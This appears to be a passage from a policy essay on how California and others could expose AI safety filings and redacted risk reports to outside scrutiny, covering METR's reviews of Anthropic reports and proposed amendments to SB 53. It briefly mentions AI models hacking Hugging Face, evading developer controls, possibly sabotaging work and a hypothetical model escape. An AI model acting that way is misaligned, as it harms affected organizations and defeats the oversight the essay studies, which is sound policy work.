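The EU's presumption in favor of releasing information about emissions can also cover studies of a product's health effects. Four members of the European Parliament asked the EU's food safety agency for unpublished studies of whether glyphosate, a common weedkiller, causes cancer. The agency refused, partly to protect the companies that owned the studies. In 2019 the General Court ruled that the studies concerned emissions into the environment, because farmers spray glyphosate on their fields and the public has an interest in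 knowing its effects there.

A similar law for AI could deny trade secret protection to safety test results and to the fact that a model had evaded its developer's controls, while still allowing it for training methods. The rule could help outsiders learn whether a filing that an agency had ignored was alarming, but it wouldn't reveal how the agency had responded.

In California, the rule alone would have little effect on the hypothetical filing, because SB 53's public-records exemption doesn't depend on trade secrets. It would have more effect on the redacted documents that developers publish. It could also help with filings to a federal agency, where commercial confidentiality is often the main reason for secrecy.

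Companies might sue over disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep safety data secret and then releases them. But Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure, because it knew the terms. Changing the rules for future filings would therefore be legally safer for a state than changing them for old ones. A court could still strike down the new rules, as a federal appeals court did in 2002 with a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public.

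The security objection is stronger for AI than for pollution, because a criminal might learn from a test result which model is best at hacking. The rule would remove only the commercial reason for secrecy, so an agency could still withhold the result to protect public safety. A colluding government could then relabel commercial secrets as security secrets, and outsiders would find out only if someone who had read the full text told them.

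### Outside review of redactions

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has done this kind of checking for Anthropic. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the five passages the company had redacted from the public version. The reviewers considered how much text was missing, whether the company's stated reasons for the redactions were right, whether the public's interest in reading a passage outweighed the company's interest in withholding it, and whether the missing text affected any of their disagreements with the report.

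Anthropic had labeled four of the redactions as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and thought the company could have published part of another passage. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on the reviewers' conclusions, so readers who couldn't see it could at least be fairly confident that it didn't conceal a disaster.

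That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a less reassuring assessment of a later report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low. The public learned that the examples counted against the company without seeing them.

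An outsider would need to know that the developer's summary in the hypothetical filing contained a serious warning and that the state had not replied to the developer. A reviewer could announce both facts without explaining how the model might escape.

An accurate public summary can still omit an uncomfortable detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup was less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed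 that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The main weakness of these reviews is that the company sets the terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing and they didn't change their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the reviewers' findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A law requiring outside review should guarantee at least those rights.

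Anthropic also had one of its own AI models check its August report for omissions and excessive redactions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model could search the company's internal messages and documents, and it finished in 24 minutes. This costs much less than hiring people, but a company's own model is hardly independent, and the review included an acknowledgement of that conflict at the start.

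Outside reviewers also create a security risk, since they could leak secrets or let hackers steal them, but Anthropic has decided that the risk is acceptable. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it would help malicious people, so it is giving a METR team "employee-like access" instead. If a private nonprofit can see that much, it is hard to argue that a state auditor can't safely see a quarterly summary.

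A developer could defeat the design by choosing a friendly reviewer or threatening to end a critical reviewer's access, and a government that wanted silence could allow this. Giving a public official the right to read the same text would help. According to LegiPlex, a website that tracks legislation, the AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have let the Attorney General read unredacted audit reports on request, while keeping them exempt from public-records law. SB 53 has no such provision.

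### What California is considering

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law, which it had originally opposed. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

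SB 53 never fit such models well. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces findings in which the Legislature described incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts." OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is also narrow, covering only conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the hypothetical model's escape, which might not involve stealing anything. The request would bring Cal OES more reports without showing anyone what the agency did with them.

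In November the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency that recommends changes to the law. According to the governor's summary, the changes would expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training and after release, and let the state order a dangerous model's immediate shutdown. The summary doesn't mention a log, a response deadline or a second reader for filings. The agency consulted four outside experts and Cal OES, which might be reluctant to recommend closer scrutiny of itself.

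The shutdown power could even give a developer more reason to want a report suppressed, because officials who acted on the warning might shut down a valuable model. With that power, officials could also no longer excuse inaction by saying they were unable to stop the danger.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53, also addresses how to get the government enough information about serious incidents. But Singer and colleagues add the question of how officials should triage it, or decide which reports need attention first. If Cal OES published its triage rules, an auditor could check whether it had followed them. For example, a rule that any warning of a possible escape must reach a specialist within a day would make it much harder for officials to defend ignoring one as a matter of judgment. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works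 at Cal OES.

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) notes that Newsom signed legislation in September to certify independent organizations that assess AI models for safety. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. Both laws could make outside reviews more trustworthy, but the reviewers will examine companies rather than Cal OES.

On December 7, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would put independent evaluators inside AI companies and strengthen enforcement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. The bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and treat the risk of AI designing its own successors as catastrophic. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI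 Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

| Proposal | Would it widen what developers report? | Would it widen who can see the official response? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request | Yes, to some incidents during training and testing | No |
| The state's November report | Yes, to more kinds of incident | Not directly |
| *Trust but Verify* | Yes, to more information about serious incidents | Possibly, if Cal OES published its triage rules |
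| Assembly Bill 1 | Yes, to more models and risks | Possibly, through the evaluators |

An evaluator working inside the company in the hypothetical case could read the warning and might notice that Cal OES had never replied. The public would benefit only if the evaluator had a right to see the company's correspondence with the state and permission to reveal that no reply had come. Bauer-Kahan, the committee chair who asked Cal OES in August whether it had received any reports, has a particular reason to want that information. Legislators could add a log, a response deadline and a yearly audit to her bill without making any filing public.
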